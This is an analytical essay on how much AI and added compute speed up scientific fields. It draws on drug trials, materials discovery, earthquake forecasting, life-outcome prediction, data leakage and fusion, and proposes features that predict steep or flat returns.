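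Even the Phase I advantage may not be due to better molecules. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Bender and colleagues' objection that most AI programs work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. Roland's data fit this objection, since most of the programs used AI to design molecules for known targets. The size of the advantage also depends on the comparison. A 75% success rate is well above the historical range of 40–65% that the cancer review uses, but only slightly above the FDA's 70%.

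Still, the Phase II result is mildly encouraging. If AI were only helping weak drugs pass Phase I, more of them should fail in Phase II, and Roland finds no sign of that. If the Phase II success rate stays the same, a higher Phase I success rate means more approved drugs per candidate entering trials, but also more Phase II trials to run. Pearlman (2026), in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, compares this to faster cars queuing at the same toll booth. Pearlman also cites the biotech investor Bruce Booth, who expects an abundance of AI-generated candidates to worsen the industry's productivity problem.

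As of November 2026, no AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval. The closest is zasocitinib, on which the FDA should decide in early 2027. Whether it counts as AI-discovered is disputable, because Nimbus discovered it by combining machine learning with physics-based simulation. Schrödinger, a company known for such simulations, stopped developing its drug SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths, according to IntuitionLabs.

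Rentosertib is a more informative test, because Insilico used AI to choose the target as well as to design the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which progressively scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose in a Phase III trial on September 9 and calls the trial the first Phase III test of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. Respiratory drugs have the lowest success rate of any area in Citeline's data, although rentosertib has already passed the two phases where many of them fail. One success would not establish that AI picks better targets, but a run of successes in Phase II and III would be strong evidence against the view that AI helps only with chemistry.

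Scannell expects AI to have a modest effect on the industry's productivity in the near term, because it has made the most progress on steps that are rarely bottlenecks in drug development. By the arithmetic above, a machine-learning model that predicted patients' responses well would be enormously valuable. But training one requires reliable data on the disease, and for poorly treated diseases the data come largely from the same laboratory models that researchers have used without finding good drugs.

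Companies also have less financial incentive to develop better disease models than new molecules. They can patent a new molecule, but once a better disease model has led to a drug that works in early trials, competitors can pursue the same biological mechanism without having paid for the model. Scannell therefore thinks companies invest too much in new chemistry and too little in better tests. His essay cites work only up to 2022, and AI has improved a great deal since, but he would have predicted the unchanged industry-wide success rates that Roland reports.

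### Predicted crystals and robot laboratories

Materials scientists face a similar gap between a promising calculation and a useful product. In 2023 Google DeepMind described GNoME, a learned model that predicts whether a crystal is stable or will tend to break down into other compounds. DeepMind used GNoME to pick out promising candidates, checked them with density functional theory (DFT) calculations, and retrained the model on the results. Over several rounds, the share of candidates that passed the check rose from under 6% to over 80%. The project found 2.2 million structures that looked stable compared with previously known materials, of which about 381,000 remained stable when also compared with one another.

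The return here is steep, but it is measured by a proxy that doesn't cover whether anyone can make the crystal or whether it would be useful. The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed the predictions in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful all at once. Google DeepMind stood by its paper and replied that other scientists had independently made hundreds of the predicted materials.

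The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, tried to automate the synthesis of predicted materials. Its software chose recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and a machine-learning model identified the products from their X-ray patterns. In 2023 its developers reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

Josh Leeman, Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab hadn't discovered any new materials. About two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds. The predictions gave each element its own fixed position in the crystal, but in the real material different elements can share positions at random, and the two versions can be hard to tell apart by X-ray. Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, replied that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory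 could do, and conceded that a person could analyse the samples better. The robots made the powders quickly enough, but the process for checking what they had made was unreliable.

MIT disavowed Aidan Toner-Rodgers's widely cited paper on how AI affected materials discovery at a large company, so its figures are not evidence.

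## Earthquakes and life outcomes

Drug developers with a poor laboratory test can at least try to build a better one. Seismologists trying to predict the next large earthquake, and sociologists trying to predict how a child's life will turn out, may have a more basic problem because their records may not contain the information they need. If that information is missing, no model can extract it, however much compute goes into training.

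### Three parts of prediction error

Suppose two nine-year-olds gave identical answers to every question in a survey. At 15, one has a grade average of 3.5 and the other 2.5. A model given only the survey answers must predict the same grade average for both, and the best such prediction, 3.0, is off by half a point for each child.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, build on this idea. Let X be the recorded inputs, Y the outcome, f(X) the model's prediction and m(X) the true average outcome among everyone with the same inputs. The expected squared error is then

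E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(Y − m(X))²] + E[(f(X) − m(X))²]

The term E[(Y − m(X))²] is the irreducible error, which comes from differences between people who look identical in the data. The rest is learning error, which some researchers divide into estimation error, from having too few examples, and approximation error, from using a model that can't represent the true pattern.

| Part of the error | What reduces it |
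|---|---|
| Irreducible error | New or better-measured inputs |
| Estimation error | More examples |
| Approximation error | A better or larger model |

Compute mainly reduces approximation error, because it lets researchers train larger models and try more of them. Irreducible error is fixed only for a given set of inputs, since a new survey question might distinguish the two children. But each added input gives the model more to learn from the same number of examples, which can increase estimation error.

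### Detecting earthquakes

Learned models are very good at detecting earthquakes that have already happened. The seismometer's recording contains the evidence, and the model has to tell a weak signal from background noise. Seismologists had also labelled millions of recordings that could be used for training. *Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhu, 2026) reports that neural networks now detect earthquakes about as reliably as a human analyst and find many small ones that older programs missed.

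Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so a modest gain in sensitivity adds many events. *Towards End-to-End Earthquake Monitoring Using a Multitask Deep Learning Model* (2025) reports that more sensitive methods often produce catalogues 5 to 10 times larger than earlier ones. *A Global-scale Database of Seismic Phases from Cloud-based Picking at Petabyte Scale* (2025) roughly estimates that one archive of recordings contains more than 54 million detectable earthquakes. A standard catalogue, which covers US earthquakes and larger ones elsewhere, lists about 4 million.

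Some of the new events are false. Software has to work out which signals at different stations came from the same earthquake, and *QuakeConsensus* (2026) describes how the software can split one earthquake into several or build one from unrelated signals. These mistakes are hard to count because an event missing from the analysts' catalogue could be a false alarm or a real earthquake that they didn't locate.

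### Forecasting earthquakes

The standard statistical model for forecasting is called ETAS, for epidemic-type aftershock sequence. It assumes that every earthquake can trigger others. Leaving out location, the expected rate of earthquakes at time t is

rate(t) = μ + Σ k(mᵢ) g(t − tᵢ)

where μ is a constant background rate and the sum covers all past earthquakes. The factor k grows with an earthquake's magnitude mᵢ, and g shrinks as time passes. The full version in one common benchmark has only nine adjustable numbers.

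In 2018 DeVries and colleagues published in *Nature* a neural network with 13,451 parameters that used estimated stress changes in the surrounding rock to predict where aftershocks would occur. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen place with aftershocks above one without. Guessing gives 0.5, the traditional stress measure scored 0.58, and the network scored 0.85.

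*One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network for aftershock pattern forecasting* (Mignan and Broccardo, 2019) matched the network's AUC of 0.85 with a two-parameter logistic regression that used a different stress measure. A three-parameter version that used distance from the rupture and how far the fault had slipped scored 0.86. The network had looked impressive because its baseline was weak, a problem that also affected deep learning models of cells. An AUC of 0.85 is less useful here than it sounds, since only 5.4% of the places the network marked as likely to have aftershocks had any.

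*EarthquakeNPP* (Stockman, Lawson and Werner, 2024) tested five later neural networks against ETAS on Californian earthquakes, and none outperformed it overall. Some matched or slightly beat ETAS on timing in some catalogues, but all five predicted location less well. The networks did worst during large earthquake sequences, when forecasts matter most.

This result is weak evidence of an error floor, because much of the networks' error was probably approximation error. None of them used the magnitudes of past earthquakes, and some used only the last 20 events, whereas ETAS uses magnitudes and the full history.

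In *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed part of this handicap by giving a network the output of ETAS as an input. They tested it on the 2016–2017 earthquakes in central Italy, forecasting events of magnitude 3 and above. When the network also received data on much smaller earthquakes, it forecast timing better than ETAS. The gain was broad but modest, with the network giving the better forecast for 55–58% of events in the most favourable settings. Its magnitude forecasts were not consistently better. The small earthquakes seem to provide some extra information about when the next earthquake will come, but little about its size.

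Zhu's model, QuakeGen, forecasts a map of aftershocks using earthquakes from the month before a main shock and the first 1.6 hours after it. Zhu trained it on 2,046 sequences and tested it on 80 from 2024 and 2025. For the week after the main shock, it typically assigned about twice as much probability as the US Geological Survey's standard model to the places where aftershocks occurred. The Survey's model spreads its forecast in a rough circle, while real aftershocks tend to follow the fault.

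QuakeGen performed only slightly better than ETAS models tuned to two regions of southern California. Its day-ahead forecasts typically explained less than 1% of the variation in where earthquakes occurred, and the ETAS forecasts did no better.

Small gains can also disappear under closer checking. *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (Alim, 2026) re-examines Alim's earlier neural network for forecasting weekly earthquake counts in the mountains of Central Asia. Most of the network's advantage over a linear model vanished once the linear model included a separate average rate for each area. The remaining 3.4% advantage came from one week in one area, out of 4,420 such combinations, and without it the network was 0.7% worse than the linear model.

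Better detection has so far improved forecasting only a little. Zhu describes the gains from feeding larger catalogues to standard models as limited. In *On the use of high-resolution and deep-learning seismic catalogs*, Mancini, Segou and colleagues (2022) attribute this partly to the 2 km grids forecasters typically use, which are too coarse to capture how small earthquakes trigger others nearby. A finer grid might therefore produce better forecasts from the same data.

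All these models mostly forecast how earthquakes follow other earthquakes. Zhu argues that aftershocks are tractable because the main shock and the first aftershocks provide a lot of information about what comes next. There is little clear signal before a main shock. Great earthquakes are also rare, so a model has few examples to learn from even if a signal exists.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

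The Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, was an unusually thorough test of whether social scientists could predict life outcomes. It used data from the Future of Families and Child Wellbeing Study, which has followed thousands of children born in large US cities around 2000. Researchers received 12,942 variables per family, covering birth to age 9, and had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grades and whether the family had been evicted. They had the outcomes for 2,121 families and predicted them for others. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy*, 160 teams took part, using methods that ranged from theory-based models to machine learning.

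The best predictions were only modestly better than a linear regression with four variables chosen by an expert. For grades, the best R², or share of the variation explained, was 0.19 on unseen families. That reduces the typical error by only 10%, because the square root of 1 − 0.19 is 0.9.

Lundberg, Salganik and colleagues then interviewed 40 of the families to find out why. They deliberately included many children whose grades were much higher or lower than predicted. Events after age 9, when the input data ended, had affected some of them. One girl's father died and her mother became depressed. A boy with a predicted average of 3.15 got 1.75 in a term when he attended online school from the basement, where he often played video games. His grades recovered after his mother made him move upstairs.

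Other causes were already present by age 9, but the survey missed them or measured them crudely. An elderly neighbour got one girl ready for school every morning while her mother was involved in illegal activities. Another girl, who failed eighth grade, described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the lowest option, which didn't capture how bad the relationship was.

A plausible explanation for a bad grade is easy to find afterwards. To reduce this risk, the team had an interviewer who didn't know the child's grades lead each conversation. The interviews still can't show how much of the error each cause explains, and they didn't reveal a few missing questions that would have fixed the predictions. Lundberg and colleagues suspect that accurate prediction would need even more variables, which would require far more families. A model with just 1,000 variables and all their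 pairwise interactions has 500,500 parameters.

*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the Challenge had simply chosen six difficult outcomes. The researchers used data from the same study to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and the median gain over a single-variable regression was 0.01.

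A few outcomes were much more predictable, including household income (0.53) and height (0.62). For height, a regression using only the child's sex reached 0.33. Adding one more input, height at age 9, raised that to 0.62, which matched the best result from thousands of models.

### Richer records

A few thousand families is a small sample, and newer methods might find patterns that these models missed. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2024), Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues treated each person's life as a sequence of events, like words in a text, and trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on these sequences. Their model, life2vec, used health and employment records for 6 million Danes, according to DTU's *Artificial intelligence can predict events in people's lives* (2023). It predicted outcomes such as early death much better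 than earlier models.

The approach did less well in a later contest. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch adults would have a child within three years. The data sets were a survey, with known outcomes for 987 people in the training set, and government records for about 4 million people. The contest scored models by F1, which combines the share of actual parents a model identifies with the share of its predicted parents who do have a child.

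| Model | Survey | Government records |
|---|---|---|
| Basic demographic facts | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Stated plans to have children | 0.64 | not recorded |
| Best model | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Adapted life2vec | not tested | 0.57 |
| Adapted large language model | not tested | 0.57 |

The best model in both cases was a combination of decision trees, an older and simpler method. The survey model scored higher partly because more people in the survey had children, which makes a high F1 easier to achieve. After Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this, the survey model scored 0.63, still no worse than the model trained on thousands of times as many people. Much of the survey's advantage came from asking people about their plans.

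*Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* also reports good results with a different input, essays by people born in Britain in 1958. Low scores in the Fragile Families data therefore don't mean that every life outcome is equally hard to predict from every kind of record.

### Telling a floor from a missing method

The Dutch contest offers several ways to look for an error floor. Adding examples tests for estimation error, and the model based on government records barely improved beyond about 100,000 people. Trying different methods tests for approximation error. Very different models scored similarly, combining them didn't help, and the best five all missed the same 21% of people who had a child. But different models can miss the same pattern, and researchers can agree on a limit too early, as hindcasts beyond the supposed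 two-week limit on weather forecasting show.

A stronger test estimates the role of chance without relying on the models' failures. Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which everyone's age, relationship and plans were known and only biological chance remained. Couples who wanted a child might take months to conceive or might lose a pregnancy, and some who didn't want one had one anyway. Even with all this information, a model could reach an F1 of only 0.86 to 0.94 on the survey, depending on how many births came from failed contraception.

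The best survey model scored 0.76, so this kind of chance explains about a quarter to three fifths of its shortfall from a perfect score. The rest could come from missing information, the limits of current methods, or other kinds of chance, such as breakups and job losses. Missing information clearly plays a part, because adding predictions from government records raised the survey model's score from 0.63 to 0.68 on a subset of people with both kinds of data.

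*As good as it gets?* proposes a more general method, which is to find cases with nearly identical inputs but different outcomes. If any reasonable model must make similar predictions for two such cases, the difference between their outcomes sets a minimum error. The method works best with few inputs and many cases. With 12,942 variables and a few thousand families, hardly any two families will be similar enough to compare.

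Earthquake forecasters can look for signs of a hidden cause, but the signs are ambiguous. In Alim's test period, a version of ETAS predicted 0.72 cases of an area having three or more earthquakes in a week, but six occurred. Unrecorded changes in the faults could produce such bursts, but so could aftershocks that trigger more aftershocks within the week. Simulations of these aftershock chains reproduced the bursts but predicted too many earthquakes overall.

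For large main shocks, nobody has a simulation of pure chance like the one for births, and there are too few examples to tell whether adding more would improve predictions. The most direct test is to record new inputs. At Parkfield, California, seismologists installed a dense network of instruments to record an expected earthquake. It came a decade late, and they detected no warning signs. This suggests that even much richer records may not contain the information needed to predict an earthquake, though the evidence comes from only one.

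## Which features of a field predict steep or flat returns

A large amount of data isn't enough to make a problem suitable for AI. The instruments at Parkfield, for example, recorded plenty of data but no warning of the earthquake. Several people who build or study AI systems have published accounts of what makes a problem suitable. These accounts overlap a lot, but none fits every field.

### Published accounts of suitable problems

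In the Nobel lecture *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, looks for three conditions: a massive search space, a clear objective to optimise, and either lots of data or an accurate and efficient simulator. Go, with about 10^170 possible positions, meets all three. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis says the known protein structures were "just about enough" data for AlphaFold.

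Griffin, Wallace and other colleagues of Hassabis at DeepMind interviewed more than two dozen experts for *A new golden age of discovery* (2024), which lists nine ingredients for a successful project. Most of them, such as partnerships and team organisation, describe how to run a project rather than which problem to choose. But Griffin and colleagues add that a good problem allows intermediate results, because one that is too hard gives no signal to improve on. They also want a measure of success that the field accepts. DeepMind's weather team used a few variables to guide its model's development, then checked the model on more than 1,300 metrics.

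In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, lists five things that would hold back an AI system much smarter than people: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, intrinsic complexity such as chaos, constraints from people such as the rules on clinical trials, and the laws of physics. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of clever theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligence would help much until someone builds a bigger accelerator.

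The economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide research into asking questions, forming ideas, designing candidates and testing them. They expect AI to help most with design, where earlier successes provide training data. They therefore contrast data-rich biology with theoretical physics, which has few unexplained observations to work from and depends more on new concepts.

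The AI researcher Jason Wei puts most weight on verification, arguing in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The tasks best suited to training have answers that everyone agrees on, and checks that are fast, work on many answers at once, contain little noise and can rank one answer above another. In a post that Willison (2025) quotes, Andrej Karpathy also calls verifiability the most predictive feature. A model can practise a task if it can start again, make many attempts and receive a reward for good ones.

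### Six features and seventeen cases

Combining these accounts with the evidence from individual fields gives six features that someone could rate before running a large model.

| Feature | A field rates "yes" if |
|---|---|
| Cheap checker | a program can judge a new answer within minutes, without an experiment |
| Data coverage | records, self-generated examples or a proven simulator include many cases of the kind people want to predict |
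| Inputs contain the answer | cases with the same recorded inputs nearly always have the same outcome |
| Mild cost exponent | ten times the compute handles a problem at least three times as large |
| Proxy close to the goal | a better score reliably means a better result in use |
| Little physical work | experiments and waiting take up little of the time between a question and a trusted answer |

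A field meets the compute threshold if the compute it needs grows no faster than roughly the square of a problem's size, so that ten times the compute can handle a problem at least about 3.2 times as large. Hassabis's "clear objective" covers both the checker and the proxy, but they need separate ratings because a program can optimise a clear objective that has little to do with what people want.

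The next table rates each case. The last column describes how the measure that matters has changed with more compute and with learned models. The two effects are hard to separate in several fields. For instance, much of the gain in protein structure prediction came from AlphaFold 2's design.

| Case | Checker | Coverage | Inputs | Cost | Proxy | Physical | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
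| Chess and Go | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | steep |
| Mathematical proof | yes | part | yes | part | yes | yes | steep |
| Weather to ten days | part | yes | part | part | yes | yes | steep |
| Forces between atoms | part | yes | yes | yes | part | yes | steep |
| Protein structure | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | part | steep |
| Docking | part | part | yes | yes | part | part | steep |
| Detecting earthquakes | part | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | steep |
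| SAT and planning problems | yes | not needed | yes | no | yes | yes | mixed |
| Turbulence with every eddy | part | no | yes | no | yes | yes | mixed |
| Offshore drilling | no | part | part | part | part | no | unclear |
| Effects of mutations | no | part | part | yes | no | part | flat |
| Cell responses | no | no | part | yes | part | no | flat |
| Climate sensitivity | no | no | part | no | no | part | flat |
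| Drugs' clinical success | no | no | no | yes | no | no | flat |
| Useful new materials | no | part | part | yes | no | no | flat |
| Timing of large earthquakes | no | no | no | yes | yes | no | flat |
| Life outcomes | no | part | no | yes | yes | part | flat |

These ratings are judgements, and another person could reasonably rate several of them differently. Chess and Go rate "yes" on coverage because a program can play itself. Weather rates "part" on the checker because forecasters have to wait only a few days to see what happened, whereas checking a new protein structure in the laboratory can take months.

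### Where the published accounts fail

Making models larger hardly improved their predictions of the effects of mutations, even though the problem looks ideal by Hassabis's conditions. A protein of 400 amino acids has 20^400 possible sequences, known natural sequences are plentiful, and ProteinGym provides a clear score. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that MSA Pairformer, with 111 million parameters, outperformed the previous leading methods on ProteinGym, and that in genomics a 200-million-parameter model beat one with 40 billion.

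Protein language models have abundant data for their training task, but data on the effects biologists want to predict are scarce. Hassabis's conditions would classify this problem correctly if they required plenty of data on the outcome people want to predict, but his stated test is less strict.

Hassabis's requirement of an accurate simulator is sensible, but for climate sensitivity nobody can check in advance whether a model meets it. Modellers can simulate as much data as they have the compute for, but they cannot confirm that a model is accurate for a doubling of carbon dioxide until the planet has warmed that much.

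Hassabis conjectures that a classical learning algorithm can efficiently model any pattern found in nature, but he doesn't ask whether the data contain the pattern. Even if he is right, an algorithm can't learn the pattern behind large earthquakes from records that leave it out. Amodei's list is better here because it includes lack of data as a separate limit.

However, Amodei's list omits misleading scores, which can waste a lot of compute. Agrawal and colleagues describe a project in which Meta and Georgia Tech used 40 million quantum-chemistry simulations to look for porous materials that could capture carbon dioxide from air. Critics objected that the proposed materials didn't bind the gas well enough, and one wished the researchers had "computed a bit less and thought a bit more". A team member replied that they had aimed to try out better techniques, not to identify new materials conclusively.

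Wei's argument has held up best in mathematics. Before the proofs of 2026, he predicted that within a few years AI would solve every solvable problem with his five properties. AI found those proofs even though they lack one of the properties, a graded reward, since a proof is either right or wrong. But his prediction is hard to refute, because anyone can say that a problem AI fails to solve was unsolvable.

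Wei's argument also applies less directly to protein structure, where checking a new answer is slow, but he notes that work done in advance can make checking fast, as an answer key does for a mathematics contest. The Protein Data Bank served as an answer key for AlphaFold. But ProteinGym is also an answer key, for the effects of mutations, so easy scoring can't explain why structure prediction improved greatly while the prediction of mutation effects barely improved.

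Agrawal and colleagues' contrast between biology and physics is too broad, because the biological cases in the table range from steep to flat. The availability of data also poorly predicted returns in mathematics. In March 2026, they described AI's strength in mathematics mainly in terms of competition problems and expected people to provide the high-level intuition for proofs. Six months later, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The agents had few earlier proofs of that kind to learn from, but a program could check each attempt.

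### The feature that sorts the cases best

Seven fields have steep returns and seven have flat ones, excluding the three mixed or unclear cases. A feature is a good predictor of steep returns if the steep fields tend to have it and the flat ones don't.

| Feature | "Yes" among 7 steep fields | "Yes" among 7 flat fields |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap checker | 2 | 0 |
| Data coverage | 5 | 0 |
| Inputs contain the answer | 6 | 0 |
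| Mild cost exponent | 4 | 6 |
| Proxy close to the goal | 5 | 2 |
| Little physical work | 5 | 0 |

The exponent relating compute to problem size is the worst predictor of whether returns are steep or flat. In most fields with flat returns, a model needs very little compute to process one more molecule, gene or family, but doing so doesn't improve the prediction much. A high exponent matters mainly in fields such as turbulence, where scientists know the equations but lack the compute to solve them in full.

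The best predictor of steep returns is whether a field's inputs contain the answer, but this is partly circular. The main reason to think that earthquake catalogues and family surveys lack the necessary information is that predictions based on them have failed. Someone rating those fields 20 years ago might well have judged that both contained it.

Comparing two questions within the same field is fairer, because the researchers and tools are similar. In four such pairs, returns are steep for the first question and flat for the second: detecting earthquakes versus predicting when they will happen, predicting a protein's structure versus the effects of its mutations, finding molecules that bind versus finding drugs that work, and forecasting weather versus estimating climate sensitivity. Data coverage is worse for the flat question in all four pairs. The cost exponent is worse in one pair,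 and each of the other features is worse in three.

A lead of one pair is weak evidence, but there is also a good reason to favour coverage. A checker that is easy to run is valuable partly because it creates coverage, since developers can train a model on every proof that passes. A proven simulator also creates coverage. Physical work matters partly because it limits how many outcomes researchers can observe. The most useful single question is therefore how many trustworthy answers of the right kind a field already has or can easily produce.

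Six of the seven steep fields have a "yes" for either the checker or coverage, and none of the flat fields do. The seventh steep field, docking, has some of both the checker and coverage. Stanford HAI similarly reports that the clearest recent breakthroughs cluster in fields with strong data infrastructure, not in those with the most sophisticated mathematical models.

### Hindsight and selection

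All of this sorting happened after the results were known. Hassabis gave his Nobel lecture four years after AlphaFold 2's success, so protein structure naturally fits his conditions. Six features with three possible ratings each give 3^6 = 729 possible profiles, and 17 cases can test very few of them. Most of the 17 cases are also famous, and people discuss them because the results were unusually good or disappointing.

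DeepMind's choice of problems adds another bias. Griffin and colleagues say that the company looks for problems with the right characteristics and puts others aside until the data or methods are ready. This is a sensible way to spend money, but DeepMind rarely finds out what would happen on a problem that doesn't meet these conditions, so a high success rate on the selected problems can't show that the conditions were necessary.

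Researchers also publish successes more readily than failures. Among the 82 papers on fluid equations that McGreivy and Hakim reviewed, only four reported that machine learning did worse than a standard solver. The papers with fair comparisons tended to claim smaller improvements than the rest, so the largest reported speed-ups tend to be the least reliable.

### Leakage

Some of the published successes are mistakes caused by data leakage, in which a model's training or inputs include information it wouldn't have in real use. This makes its test score too high. For instance, a model that predicts high blood pressure from a list of the patient's medicines can do very well by identifying patients who already take blood-pressure drugs.

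Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 reviews that had found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. They sorted the errors into eight types, including duplicates shared between training and test data, and training on events later than those in the test data. By May 2024, the list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. In law, one review found problems in 156 of 171 papers.

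These counts don't measure what share of all papers have leakage, because Kapoor and Narayanan looked for reviews that had already found errors. They also studied civil war prediction, where four papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex models clearly outperformed logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage, the complex models were no longer substantively better in any of the four.

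In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) deliberately introduced different mistakes on 2,047 datasets and measured how much each one inflated AUC, a metric on which guessing scores 0.5.

| Mistake | Average rise in AUC |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the data before separating the test set | less than 0.005 |
| Stopping training when the test score peaks | 0.008 |
| Choosing among models by their test scores | 0.040 |
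| Reporting the best of ten random starts | 0.045 |

A rise of 0.04 is enough to create a false advantage over a simple baseline, but it can't make an unpredictable outcome look predictable. The problem is worst with small datasets. Roth's median dataset had about 1,900 rows, and the gain from choosing the best random start had disappeared by 5,000 rows.

An error with a small average effect can still have a large effect in a single study, though. One of the civil war papers filled in missing values using the training and test data together, a kind of preparation error that Roth found nearly harmless on average. Roth's experiments also don't cover inputs that give the answer away, like the blood-pressure drugs, which can inflate a score much more. The datasets were all tables of numbers and categories, so the results may not carry over to images or text.

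Leakage is still a problem. *bioLeak* (2026) cites a 2025 study by van de Mortel and van Wingen, who found that practices prone to leakage were common enough in psychiatric imaging to affect the field's combined conclusions. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan expect things to get worse before they get better. The reporting standard in Princeton University's *REFORMS* helps researchers find such errors before they publish.

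Leakage probably doesn't explain the steep results in the table. Most of them come from tests that a model can't pass by seeing the answers early, such as games against opponents, checked proofs, daily weather forecasts, the blind CASP contest and laboratory tests of docked molecules. Earthquake detection and atomic forces depend more on test sets that researchers separated themselves, so those ratings are a little less certain. Among the flat cases, the Fragile Families Challenge also kept the answers hidden. Leakage usually makes results look too good, so it is less likely to explain a flat result than a steep one.

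### Features that people can build

A field's ratings can change, often because somebody spent years on work that had little to do with AI. Mathematicians had no easy way to check most research proofs until users of the proof assistant Lean built up its library, Mathlib. Many AI companies now use Lean to train their models.

The Protein Data Bank gave structural biology good coverage because professional curators developed common standards and journals required researchers to deposit their data. Griffin and colleagues contrast it with the Sequence Read Archive in genomics. Many researchers have to deposit data there too, but the standards are inconsistent, so others often have to reprocess the data before combining them. Government money can also help. The Materials Project, which the Obama administration launched, provided the data for GNoME's crystal predictions.

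Automated laboratories could improve both coverage and the share of physical work by running more experiments with fewer people. They help only if they can also identify what they have made, which was the A-Lab's main difficulty.

Amodei expects AI to build some of the missing features itself. He argues that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering cells, drives perhaps more than half of the progress in biology, and that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. His best example is CRISPR, a bacterial immune system that biologists had known about since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn into a gene-editing tool. The delay suggests that someone could have had the idea sooner, but we can't infer from it how many equally valuable ideas are available now.

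A feature can take decades to build, as the Protein Data Bank did, so a field's current ratings are a better guide to its returns over the next few years than over the next thirty.

### Rating a field in advance

A forecaster can avoid some hindsight bias by writing down the ratings before anyone runs the large model. The forecaster should first state a goal that someone could check later, and keep it separate from any proxy. Two people who know the field should then rate the six features independently and explain each rating.

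A forecaster should predict steep returns only if the field has an easy way to check results or good coverage, and also rates at least "part" on both the inputs and the proxy. This rule is better than adding up the ratings, because a "yes" on cost can't make up for missing information. The cost exponent affects how large the gains will be, and physical work affects how soon they matter outside the computer. If possible, the forecaster should test the prediction by raising compute at least a hundredfold, with the data and method fixed, and scoring the results on cases nobody has seen.

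Fusion power is a useful test case because Hassabis names it as a problem that meets his conditions. Most designs heat a gas into a plasma, in which electrons separate from their atoms, and many hold the plasma in place with magnets inside a doughnut-shaped machine called a tokamak. Controlling the plasma and building a power plant are different goals, so they need separate ratings.

| Feature | Controlling the plasma's shape | Building a working power plant |
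|---|---|---|
| Cheap checker | part: a simulator gives a quick test | no: the test is a reactor |
| Data coverage | yes: a fast, accurate simulator exists | no: nobody has run such a plant |
| Inputs contain the answer | yes: sensors track the magnetic field | part: wear on materials is uncertain |
| Mild cost exponent | part | no: the plasma is turbulent |
| Proxy close to the goal | yes | no: good control doesn't guarantee cheap power |
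| Little physical work | part | no |

The rule predicts steep returns for controlling the plasma, but this is a weak test of the rule because DeepMind had already succeeded at this task. Between 2019 and 2021, its researchers worked with the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne to train a program in a simulated tokamak. The institute's new simulator made up for a shortage of data.

The rule predicts that ten times the compute will hardly change when a fusion plant first sells electricity. ITER, the international fusion project, began building its tokamak in 2013 and won't start plasma experiments until the mid-2030s at the earliest. Smaller reactors could shorten the wait, as could releasing decades of unpublished data from publicly funded experiments, because either would improve coverage. The prediction would look wrong if new reactors repeatedly worked as simulated on the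 first attempt, because engineers could then replace much of the building and testing with computation.

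## How a faster stage changes the pace of a whole field

A perfect plasma simulator would speed up only part of the work on a fusion plant, because engineers would still have to build the reactor and test it. Most research combines work computers can speed up with work they can't. As analysis and planning get faster, building, testing and waiting take up a larger share of the total time.

### The limit set by slow work

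Suppose a biology project takes ten months, with four in the laboratory and six at a desk planning, analysing data and writing. If AI makes the desk work ten times as fast, those six months shrink to 0.6. The project then takes 4.6 months, so it is about 2.2 times as fast. More generally, if a share f of the time can't be shortened and the rest becomes k times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

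1 / (f + (1 − f)/k)

As k grows, the overall speed-up approaches 1/f. With f = 0.4, the limit is 2.5 times, even if desk work takes no time. Making desk work 100 times as fast instead of 10 times raises the overall speed-up only from 2.2 to just under 2.5. Halving f would double the limit, so once desk work is fast, a modest improvement in the laboratory speeds up the whole process more than a huge one at the desk.

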